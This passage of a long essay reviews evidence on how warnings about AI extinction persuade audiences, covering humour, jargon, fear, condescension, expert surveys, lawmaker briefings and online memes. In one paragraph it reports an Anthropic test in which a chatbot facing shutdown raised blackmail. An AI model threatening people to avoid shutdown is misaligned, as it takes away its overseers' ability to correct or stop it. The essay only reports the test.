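This may be partly because the cartoons weren't very funny. People rated even the serious version at about 4.3 out of 7 for humour, and the best joke added only half a point. The jokes were also about cars being careful on the road, so they can't show how people would judge a scientist who joked about human extinction.

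These results predict that the joking version of the warning will divide its audience, since people who laugh may think better of the speaker and the rest may think worse. According to the University of Miami's *Understanding the many uses of humor* (2026), Nick Carcioppolo reached a similar conclusion about humorous messages in general, using surveys and experiments to identify groups that are more and less open to them.

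Much of this research does not isolate the effect of humour. Miczo and Zhao's *The Effects of Humor in the Media* reviewed 47 articles on humour experiments and found that most simply compared a funny item with an unfunny one. Such items often also differ in length, argument or speaker. The invented warning has the same problem, because the joking version leaves out the call for a ban.

### Easy texts and technical words

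The case for simple language is stronger than the case for humour, but simple language can also make readers less inclined to rely on experts. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017), people without specialist training read articles about science, some written for the general public and others for experts. They agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgement of them, which the researchers call the easiness effect. Earlier experiments by Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues had found that easy texts also made readers more willing to rely on themselves instead of experts.

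One explanation is that when a text is easy to read, people assume its subject is easy to judge. A reader who understands every sentence of the simplified warning may feel that she understands how to control superintelligent machines, although the text doesn't cover this.

The predicted gain in agreement would help campaigners, but readers' confidence in their own judgement could also help the other side. The reply "If it misbehaves, we'll unplug it" is as easy to read as the warning "They have no way to control them." Readers who feel able to judge the warning without help will feel equally able to judge the reply, and they may hear the reply last. The effect also weakens any message that relies on authority, because readers who think they can settle the question themselves have less reason to care which scientists signed a statement.

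Technical words have the opposite problem. In studies published in 2019 and 2020, Shulman, Bullock and colleagues gave adults short texts about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting, with or without jargon. Those who read the jargon felt less interested in science and less qualified to discuss it. Letting them look up definitions did not solve this, which suggests that jargon makes readers feel shut out as well as confused.

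Jargon also made people resist the texts more and see the technologies as riskier. The texts described new technologies without warning against them, so readers who resisted a text would become more doubtful about the technology. If resistance explains the result, jargon should weaken an extinction warning, because readers who resisted the warning would become more doubtful about the danger.

*You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026) reports a study in which researchers explained a security technology, a protected area inside a computer's processor, to people without technical training. Participants answered questions better when the explanation contained the answer than when they had to work it out. The researchers advise avoiding jargon, but short words alone would not help readers work out what a text leaves unsaid. A reader of the simplified warning learns that companies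 can't control the machines, but may not work out that testing a dangerous machine after its release could be too late. A campaigner who needs readers to know this should state it explicitly.

Comparisons are another way to simplify. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, a meta-analysis, found that metaphors were on average only slightly more persuasive than literal language (r = 0.07). The effect rose to 0.42 when a single new metaphor came early in the message and described something familiar. Superintelligence is not familiar to most people, so comparing it to a bomb or a new species probably won't produce the larger effect.

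Writers can also make a message more personal. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, studied 1,654 American parents who read about the climate in 2050. Some read a formal report, while others read the same content as a conversational letter, either from a stranger living in 2050 or from their own child as an adult. The letters made parents feel more for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy. Parents who read a letter were three or four percentage points more likely to donate to a tree-planting charity, but this difference could be due to chance.

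The researchers counted only parents who had opened both of the futures described to them, which left 659 in the report group and 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. If the groups started out the same size, many more people gave up on the letters. Those who kept reading may have been unusually interested, which makes the lack of any clear effect on policy support even less promising. Making the simplified warning friendlier would not necessarily increase support for it.

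### Whether AI "thinks"

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of wording in texts about AI. It examined human-like language, which critics often say exaggerates what AI can do. Between January and May 2026, the researchers gave Americans seven or eight pages about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems, which suggest films, products and other things. The human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think", where the other version referred to the mechanisms behind them. A separate group, in what the researchers called the "Doomsday" condition, read three unedited articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI.

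Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether humans might lose control of AI and whether safety testing works. The human-like wording made little or no difference. The Doomsday articles shifted people's views substantially, and afterwards people also used more human-like language to describe a chatbot.

This suggests that whether to write that AI "wants" something is a minor choice for campaigners, and that the content of a warning matters far more. But the Doomsday articles differed from the others in subject, argument and emotion, so the experiment can't show which of these affected readers. Style may also still matter, because adding a joke or an insult is a much bigger change than replacing "think" with "mechanisms".

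Human-like wording may have made the text about chatbots easier to follow. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. Of the 200 people in each chatbot group, 175 passed with the human-like text and 162 with the other. This difference could be due to chance, and the two groups who read about recommendation systems did almost equally well, with 191 and 190 passing.

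### Controlling language and condescension

The patronising version of the warning insults the reader's ability and pressures her to agree. Psychologists know much more about the effects of pressure than about the effects of such insults. According to reactance theory, people who feel that their freedom to choose is under threat want to defend it, and may do so by rejecting the advice or disliking the person who gives it.

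Dillard and Shen (2005), in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication*, tested this with messages about flossing and drinking. They wrote a controlling version of each message, which told readers that they had no real choice, and a milder version, which invited them to consider the advice. Then they measured the reaction in three ways:

- They asked whether the message had tried to pressure or manipulate the reader, or make a decision for her.
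- They asked how irritated, annoyed and angry she felt.
- They had her write down her thoughts, and counted those that were hostile to the message.

Anger and hostile thoughts formed a single reaction, which made people less favourable to the advice and less willing to follow it. The phrase "any sensible person must agree" is controlling language, so going by this research, the patronising version should do worse than the plain one, even among readers who don't mind the remark about their technical knowledge.

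Small changes to a message can reduce reactance. Miller, Lane and colleagues (2007) added a short postscript to health messages reminding readers that the choice was theirs, and readers then felt less threatened. A campaigner could end the warning with "Read the arguments on both sides and decide for yourself." Humour might also help, since a joke gives readers something to enjoy while they are being advised. Skalski (2009) expected the pleasure of a funny public service advertisement to affect both reactance and the speaker's credibility. But a joke about people who can't see the danger would presumably increase reactance.

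These experiments may overstate how much warnings about AI annoy readers. A message about flossing tells readers what to do, whereas a warning about superintelligence mostly asks governments to restrict a few companies, which leaves readers almost as free to act as before. The warning instead threatens their freedom to make up their own minds. That could still annoy them, but an experiment on flossing can't measure how much.

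There is less research on condescension itself. Some of the most direct evidence comes from care homes, where staff sometimes speak to old people in a sing-song voice with pet names and very short sentences. Williams, Herman and colleagues (2009), in *Elderspeak Communication*, analysed videos of residents with dementia and found that they were about twice as likely to resist care after this kind of speech as after normal adult speech. The study was not a randomised experiment, so staff may have spoken that way because a resident was already upset. Residents with dementia receiving care are also in a very different situation from healthy adults reading a post about AI.

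Still, simplification and condescension are easy to confuse because this style of speech combines short sentences with treating an adult like a child. An experiment on AI would need to separate them by testing an easy and a difficult text, each with and without a line that questions the reader's ability. Until someone does this, the claim that simple extinction messages make people feel talked down to remains a guess. The jargon experiments suggest the opposite, since difficult words made people feel less qualified.

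### Fear, and something to do about it

All four versions of the warning mention everyone dying, so research on fear applies to each of them. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages had a positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations (a correlation of about 0.14), almost the same as the average effect of humour.

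The researchers found no circumstances in which fear made things worse on average. This contradicts the common belief that frightening people makes them look away. Some messages worked better than others, especially those that told people they could do something effective about the danger and those that recommended a single act, such as getting a vaccination, rather than a habit they would have to keep up.

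A standard explanation is that frightened people tend to reduce the danger if they believe they can. Otherwise, they can still reduce their fear, for example by deciding that the message is exaggerated. Every version of the invented warning fails on this point because it calls for government action and gives readers nothing to do. Adding "Write to your representative this week" would give them one thing to do, though they might doubt that it would work.

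In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna reports an experiment on fear in warnings about AI extinction, which she ran for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups, one of which was a control. The other three each read an article about catastrophic AI risk that was either frightening, hopeful, or frightening at first and hopeful by the end.

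| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Highest after the frightening article |
| Support for a six-month pause | The frightening article had the strongest effect |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles beat the control group; the hopeful one scored highest, but not by enough to rule out chance |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Slightly higher after the frightening and hopeful articles |

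The frightening article raised the share of people who called the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who called it extremely low to a third of that in the control group. But readers also found the article less credible, which weakened its effect on how much risk they saw.

The results for regulation agree with Tannenbaum and colleagues. People who thought that regulation would work were more likely to support it, and the hopeful article did more to convince readers that it would. But fear also predicted more support, and the difference between the articles may be due to chance. The hopeful article also described promising work on reducing the risks, so it gave readers different information as well as a different mood. The results therefore do not establish that hope creates greater support for regulation, as an automatically generated comment on Johanna's post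 claimed.

Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and that the work is "highly imperfect". She used only one article for each emotion, so one especially good or bad text could have produced the result. Her experiment is still the best evidence on the tone of extinction messages, because it used such messages.

*Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026) found that people who felt fearful were more likely to support climate policies, but people who felt dread were less likely to. The researchers measured people's feelings and did not change them, so something else could explain both the feelings and the opinions. The difference makes sense if people feel dread when they expect something terrible and can't prevent it. A warning that "we could all die", with no suggestion for the reader, seems more likely to produce dread than a warning with a plan.

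### Applying climate and vaccine research to AI

Climate and vaccine campaigners can truthfully tell a doubtful audience that nearly all the relevant experts agree, but people who warn of AI extinction can't, because there is no consensus among AI researchers that AI will or probably will cause human extinction. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two preregistered experiments from 2026 in which statements of scientific consensus increased support for "socially good" AI. But if a campaigner claimed a consensus about extinction, any listener who looked up the dissenters would have a reason to distrust the rest of the message.

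It is more accurate to say that many researchers take the risk seriously, but that message is weaker and sometimes reassures people, as AI Impacts found when it told Americans that experts put the chance at around 5%. Findings about messages that rely on expert agreement therefore apply poorly to warnings about AI.

Satire also depends on consensus, though less obviously. The Onion's fake scientist is funny to people who know that climate scientists aren't conspiring. Becker and Anderson note that some viewers take complicated irony literally, which is more likely when they don't share the background. Suppose an invented AI executive announces, "We have asked the machine whether it is safe, and it was very persuasive." A reader who already worries about AI sees the joke, but someone else may think the company is checking its products. Yeo and colleagues' joke posts about AI amused people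 but similar ones about global warming didn't, which shows that results don't carry over reliably from one subject to another, even within science communication. Their AI data also date from 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

Research on fear is limited in a different way, because many of the messages studied concern threats to the reader's own health and recommend something that protects her, such as a vaccine or a test. No individual can protect herself from superintelligence. Climate change is a closer comparison, since one person's vote or letter makes almost no difference there either, but people can see floods and install solar panels. The advice to include an effective action is therefore probably sound for AI, but harder to follow.

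The easiness effect comes from how people read, so it does not depend on experts agreeing and should apply to warnings and reassurances alike. But the confidence it gives readers does more harm when experts do agree. A reader who trusts her own judgement about vaccines over a near-unanimous profession is making a clear mistake. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, so deferring to them would not give her an answer, although an easy text still leaves her less aware of how much she doesn't know.

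Of these findings, reactance probably applies best to warnings about AI extinction, and disagreement among experts may strengthen it. "Any sensible person must agree" is irritating even in a message about flossing, where it is nearly true. It is false in a message about extinction because well-known AI researchers disagree about the risk, and a reader who knows this can distrust the speaker as well as dislike the tone.

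Testing these predictions would not be expensive. A researcher could rewrite the four versions to make the same demand, then randomly assign people to receive one of them or no message. About 230 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the average for humour, so the experiment would need fewer people than Johanna's. Detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many. Asking the same people again after a week would show whether anyone who laughed off the joking version had begun to take it seriously.

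## Talks, briefings and the reactions of experts

In most of the experiments so far, people read a short text alone on a screen. Campaigners also explain the danger in person, at public talks and in politicians' offices, where listeners can ask questions and raise objections. Most of the evidence on these meetings comes from their organisers.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares kept the fullest record of such a meeting, a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, who favours stating the danger bluntly, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

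Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate the mean, which rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The larger rise in the median, which their abstract emphasises, is less informative, because the median can only move a whole range at a time and a few people can shift it by 20 points. The mean is also approximate, because it counts a move from 39% to 41% as a rise of 20 points and a move from 41% to 59% as no change. A simple count avoids putting a size on each change: of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 a lower one and 54 the same one.

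People who knew little about the subject moved most.

| How much people had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

The simplest explanation is that an argument changes people's minds mainly when it is new to them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have gained more from the objections, but only two of the ten changed their views. Even if experts were as likely to move up as people who had heard a great deal, there would be about a one in twelve chance that none of the ten would. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds may have felt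 that they had known very little before. That would exaggerate the pattern.

People also became more confident in their estimates, and newcomers gained the most confidence. Those whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that beliefs really changed. But the easiness effect could also explain the extra confidence, if a clear speaker makes the subject seem easy to judge.

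Chance can't explain the overall rise, because random errors would have lowered about as many estimates as they raised. Social pressure might explain part of it, although the survey was anonymous. A comparison group would have helped, such as another audience hearing an equally good talk from a sceptic. If that audience's estimates had fallen by six points, the most likely conclusion would be that audiences tend to move toward the speaker's view.

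The audience was also far from typical. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered a similar question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, but without being told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. At Harvard, 93% already agreed with the CAIS statement before Soares spoke and 96% agreed afterwards, so the event is weak evidence of how doubters would react.

Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Soares also had a stake in the result, since he was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. But he and Kestin published their exact questions and the number of people who moved in each direction, so readers can check their interpretation.

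### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Wilson reports a much larger effect from much less effort. He randomly assigned 100 Americans one of four readings about AI risk, which took about three minutes on average, and then asked how it had affected their concern. Of these, 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who were much more concerned. Twenty participants were his friends and family, who he says had listened to him talk about AI risks for months.

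Wilson did not measure anyone's concern before the reading, and every participant read a warning. His result therefore depends on people knowing how much their concern had changed and reporting it accurately. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show that people often do neither. When asked how much an opinion has changed, many people use the question to express their current opinion.

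Graham and Coppock's main example is Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. After reading about the accusation, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to vote for him. But when the researchers told only a random subset of people about the accusation, Democrats who were told and Democrats who weren't were about equally likely to support him. Most of the 87% presumably meant that they disliked Cornish, and would have opposed him anyway. Most Republicans said the accusation made no difference to them, yet in the experiment it cut their support by two points on a seven-point scale.

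When people reported how information had changed their opinions, their answers pointed in the opposite direction from the experimental result in 12 of 20 comparisons. *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the paper, gives the same count. When Graham and Coppock asked people for their opinion and then what it would have been without the information, the answers pointed the wrong way in only 3 of the 20 comparisons.

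Some of Wilson's readers may have done what the Democrats did and used the question to express a view they already held. If 55 of his 100 readers chose "more concerned" because they were already worried, and the reading changed the minds of another 24, he would still get 79%. These numbers are invented, and the real bias may be smaller, since Graham and Coppock found that people without a party used the question this way less, and many people have weaker opinions about AI than about politicians. But other studies suggest that the exaggeration is large. At Harvard, 33% of people raised their estimates of the danger after an hour, and in AI Impacts' main survey, 20% did so after reading an argument. Concern can rise while estimates stay the same, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference from Wilson's result.

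Wilson also misreads one of his statistics. He says the effect size for concern, a Cohen's f of 0.228, confirms that short readings can change people's minds. In his analysis, this number measures how much the four groups differed. It would be zero if all four readings had raised everyone's concern equally, so it can't show that the readings had any effect. The differences between the groups were also small enough to be due to chance.

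### What experts know and what they object to

Unlike most of the public, AI experts can judge some of the technical claims for themselves. In surveys, they are less alarmed than the public on average. Field thinks many of them are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% took part.

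Field asked the experts how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would also seek things such as its own survival, because they help it reach the goal. The idea is important to warnings about extinction because it explains how an AI could come into conflict with people without hating them. Of the experts, 63% had never heard the term or knew only its name, and 21% knew it fairly well or very well. Field's abstract says that only 21% had "heard of" it, which understates their knowledge.

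The question also tested whether experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" more than whether they understood the idea. Of those surveyed, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so many of them evidently accepted the idea without knowing the term.

Field divides the experts' opinions into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can switch off, while others expect it to become an agent that people may be unable to control. Those who knew the safety terms leaned toward the second view. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

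The main correlation Field reports between unfamiliarity and low concern is weak, though he calls the link strong. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. About ten of the participants were safety researchers, who know terms like this from their work and were by far the most worried, so they could be responsible for much of the correlation. Field recruited most of these researchers through the fellowship he was on.

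Some experts criticised the text they had read. One wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Two others, probably responding to Aschenbrenner's scenario of the near future, objected to predictions based on extending a trend. One pointed out that if Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) continued for long enough, transistors would become smaller than the smallest length that physicists consider meaningful. Other experts complained that people confuse catastrophic risk with evil machines from films, or that talk of rogue AI hides slower damage such as inequality and fake news.

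Field published only a selection of the comments, so the published comments don't show how common each objection was. But explaining instrumental convergence would not answer the criticism of trend lines, because a person can understand why a superintelligence would be dangerous and still see no reason to expect one soon.

### Where the arguments part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied such disagreements on a larger scale. They used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models listed the claims behind each conclusion and sorted them into types. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction in pairs and looked for the claims at the root of each disagreement.

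| Type of claim | Example | Share of all claims | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | A personal AI assistant would block manipulation by other AIs | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

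About two thirds of the basic disagreements concerned forecasts or cause and effect. Relatively few were about current facts, and even fewer about values.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, dismisses the danger, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks that controlling superintelligence is impossible. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with defences improving alongside it, as spam filters did with spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because engineers would have to keep the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a serious mistake.

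Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and a language model can misread an argument. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which suggests that the first step of the analysis was reliable. Koçak and colleagues also note that the reasons people give in public may not be their actual reasons for holding a view, but they cite an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months and reached the same conclusion about the causes of disagreement.

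### Too much knowledge or too little

Experts might resist extinction warnings because they know enough to see flaws in the argument, or because they have never properly encountered it. If the first explanation were right, those who knew the argument best should worry least, but in Field's survey they worried slightly more. At Harvard, people who had already heard a great deal about the subject started with about the same estimates as newcomers, so even the self-described experts in that audience were not especially sceptical.

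Unfamiliarity may not cause the scepticism, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary than people who think the danger absurd. A better test is to give experts the argument and see whether they change their minds. Field's reading experiment did this, but it was too small to settle the question.

Unfamiliarity with the argument could explain some of the scepticism among ordinary AI researchers, many of whom know little about safety research. It is a poor explanation for the views of the most prominent sceptics, who have debated the question for years. The experts in the earlier project spent months discussing the subject with their opponents, and according to Koçak and colleagues their views barely converged.

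Speakers addressing experts have to defend their forecasts and their explanation of how people would lose control of AI. Telling experts that they disagree only because they haven't read enough is likely to sound condescending, especially to those who have read the relevant work.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by recruiting several hundred machine-learning researchers who don't know the safety literature and randomly assigning half to a short course on it, with a teacher who answers their objections. If the two groups still gave similar estimates of the extinction risk a month later, unfamiliarity could not be the main obstacle.

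### Briefing politicians

Politicians rarely have the experts' knowledge or the time to acquire it. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes meetings she led with British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks.

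She starts by showing her audience the CAIS statement and who signed it, then explains what worries the signatories. If she opened with the claim that AI could kill everyone, listeners would ask why they should believe her. Some politicians reply that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. She answers that Hinton and Bengio also signed, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

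Other objections had little to do with the theory of superintelligence. One parliamentarian was sure that if a company's AI posed an unacceptable risk, "the board will stop it". A staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Some despaired of controlling AI because governments hadn't even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. Another person interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that, García Martínez began to mention practical steps earlier, a change that the research on fear supports.

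Parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that a meeting was a waste of time, so García Martínez gives more weight to what they do afterwards. One in three of those she met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign statement publicly. Her later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that the campaign had more than 100 supporters by February 2026. Staffers and MPs had warned her at the start, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it."

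That prediction was wrong, which is the campaign's most useful result for the dispute over tone. The signatures are public, so this result doesn't depend on García Martínez's impressions. But signing doesn't necessarily mean believing that AI could cause extinction. The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk should be a global priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. The only claims it makes directly are that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems. Andrea, in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, accordingly describes the supporters as recognising a threat to national security.

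It is also uncertain how many signatures the briefings produced. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza counts 125 supporters by May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, and says that nearly half of the politicians who were not yet supporters signed after a meeting. That is about 80 signatures, so about 45 supporters must have signed without being won over at a briefing. García Martínez says that recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, because MPs saw colleagues they trusted involved. Some later supporters may therefore have been responding more to their colleagues than to the warning. She also attributes the growing interest partly to sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development.

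lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they disclose. They compare the campaign with eight others and rank it among the fastest. This depends on whom one counts. ControlAI's supporters include peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and only about 46 of them are MPs. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. It had a sympathetic press and well-connected leaders, though, while ControlAI started without contacts and with an unfamiliar subject.

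Totals in such reports can also mislead readers. ControlAI says it has briefed "over 100 members of Congress and staff". About nine months into the American campaign, lgonza wrote that the group had met 18 members of Congress, along with staff from more than 90 offices.

Advocates' reports are good evidence of what politicians ask and which objections they raise. They can also show that something is possible, as the signatures do. They can't show that mentioning extinction worked better than leaving it out, because ControlAI used only one version of its statement. They also don't cover politicians who ignored the invitation, who may be less open to the warning than those who listened for 45 minutes.

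ControlAI could test its briefings fairly cheaply when it enters a new parliament by inviting a randomly chosen half of the members in the first year and the rest in the second. At the end of the first year, it could compare how many members in each half had signed its statement or spoken about superintelligence. Counting everyone invited, including those who declined, would keep the comparison fair. The test might understate the effect if supporters persuaded colleagues in the other half.

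## Memes, short videos and viral posts

Someone who posts a warning about AI extinction online can't see when a reader is puzzled and explain the point again, as they could when briefing a politician. They also have little control over the post once it is up. Software determines who sees it, other people shorten and reword it, and it reaches readers who know nothing about the speaker or the argument. The evidence on how extinction messages are received online consists mostly of individual cases and counts of views, likes and minutes watched.

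### How a warning changes as it spreads

Most social media platforms predict which posts a user will click on, watch, like, share or answer, and put those at the top of the feed. If many of the first viewers respond to a post, the platform shows it to more people. An angry reply counts as a response, but a reader who thinks over a warning about AI and scrolls on does very little to spread it. Posts that provoke people therefore have an advantage over posts that only inform them.

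*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports Drew Spartz's account of changing the title of one of his YouTube videos about AI safety. The video described a test by Anthropic in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmail. Hardly anyone watched it at first. Spartz then replaced the word "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. The more alarming word may account for most of the increase, but he didn't test the two titles side by side, so other things may have helped.

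Political campaigns now write with social media in mind. Annabelle Long, a speechwriter for a Senate campaign, says in Mangubat's *How the DNC won the FYP* (2026) that her team designed speeches to work both in the room and in "clip-sized increments". Extinction warnings are hard to clip this way because they depend on conditions. The danger would come from systems that don't exist yet, and only if companies build them before anyone can control them. A ten-second clip has room for the conclusion and perhaps one of the conditions.

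People who reshare a post can also remove its qualifiers. Garbage Day's *I'm not sure disinfo campaigns on X still work* gives an example from September 2026 that is unrelated to AI. Alex Plitsas, a CNN analyst, wrote on X that President Trump was reviewing options for a strike on Yemen, and added that it might happen on another day "or not at all". A few hundred people shared his post. Accounts that repackage news then wrote that the United States was preparing a large-scale operation. One of these versions got thousands of shares, so most people who saw the story did not see Plitsas's qualifier. The account that posted it had about 200,000 followers, which may explain its spread as much as the wording does.

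Jokes can lose their meaning when they reach strangers. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a poster at a July 2026 protest against AI development in San Francisco that read "WE WANT OUR GLORIOUS TRANSHUMANIST FUTURE BACK". Insiders can read it as a joke at their own expense, because they know that many people who fear superintelligence once looked forward to technology that would extend and improve human life. A passer-by may not know the word "transhumanist", or may conclude that the protesters want to merge people with machines. This differs from message discounting because the passer-by never gets the joke.

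### The dispute over AI safety memes on Reddit

In 2025, users of LessWrong, a forum for people interested in careful reasoning and AI risk, argued at length about memes (jokes, usually in picture form, that people copy and adapt). A campaigner had been posting memes and other short items about AI risk several times a day on Facebook and on many subreddits, Reddit's subject forums. The user who started the argument, just_browsing, also thinks AI safety is a pressing issue and typically agrees with the facts behind the memes, so the dispute was about presentation.

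just_browsing found the memes unfunny and dated, like a company's attempt at humour. The posts also seemed to convey feelings instead of facts, and to aim at convincing readers without making them any smarter. The complaint likened them to the campaigns of PETA, an animal rights group known for provocative publicity. just_browsing had become vegan because of an essayist's work and videos of male chicks being ground up, not because of PETA. The example is an awkward one, since few videos convey feelings more strongly than those. It suggests that the objection was less to emotion than to emotion without much information.

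A more serious objection was that one meme was condescending. As just_browsing read it, the meme implied that all objections to extinction risk are easy to debunk and that "you would be stupid to not believe" in it, though many thoughtful people have studied the question and found it hard. This objection doesn't depend on whether people find the meme funny.

Defenders replied that memes aren't essays and aren't supposed to make people think deeply. Some thought an average member of these subreddits would learn something from them. This is a fair answer to the charge of shallowness, but it doesn't justify the meme about objections, because a short message can leave out counterarguments without implying that only stupid people find them convincing.

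Another reply was that LessWrong's members expect one another to explain rather than persuade, but people elsewhere never agreed to that rule. A campaign is meant to prevent a disaster, not to improve its members' thinking as a forum is, so a campaigner may reasonably appeal to feelings. One commenter went further and defended using whatever persuasion works on most people, to which someone replied that lying works too. Even a campaign that doesn't have to explain the whole argument therefore needs some limit, and both sides could accept accuracy as one. Others on LessWrong thought they had a legitimate interest in the memes because outsiders might assume the memes represent everyone who worries about AI.

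The comparison with PETA did not settle much either, and nobody offered a measurement of the group's effect. PETA's defenders listed its successes, including welfare improvements at McDonald's in the 1990s. But by PETA's own account, McDonald's gave way after two years of negotiations and more than 400 demonstrations. That suggests sustained pressure on one company can work, but it is weak evidence about memes. An animal activist argued that PETA makes people angry and still changes their view of how to treat animals, while just_browsing suspected that it might have put people off veganism but admitted to not knowing.

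The only figures in the dispute were Reddit scores, which reflect users' votes for and against a post. A commenter who spent about five minutes looking through the campaigner's posts found that most had at least average scores for their subreddit and a few were very popular. Replies were often sceptical but rarely derisive. Another commenter had noticed that r/singularity, where many members had long welcomed rapid AI progress, was much more receptive to safety concerns than it had been six months earlier.

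just_browsing answered that high scores are also what one would expect if people who dislike the posts leave. An invented subreddit with 1,000 regular readers shows how this works. Suppose that one in ten readers votes on any given meme, and that 300 of those who dislike the memes eventually give up on the subreddit.

| | Readers who like the memes | Readers who dislike them | Upvotes | Downvotes | Share of votes that are upvotes |
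|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 400 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 300 leave | 600 | 100 | 60 | 10 | 86% |

The memes now look far more popular, which would look like success to the campaigner, but nobody has changed their mind and 300 people no longer see them.

The argument is sound, but just_browsing had no count of people leaving and knew of no way to see what a subreddit's front page had looked like months before. The same doubt applies to the change in r/singularity. Its members may have changed their minds, worried newcomers may have joined, or enthusiasts may have left. Developments in AI during those six months could have caused any of these without the memes. Reddit comments are public, so a researcher could pick people who commented before the memes became common and check whether they stayed and what they wrote later. That would still miss the many readers who never comment.

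### Paid creators and what they are told

Some campaign groups now pay or train people who know how to hold an audience. ControlAI is one of them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow got 1.8 million, mainly because those creators already had large audiences.

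| Programme | Support | What creators do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's collaborations | Payment for videos on established channels | Make a video on AI risk | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Future of Life Institute's media accelerator | 30 projects so far, with planned spending of $100,000 a month | Develop content on AI safety | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
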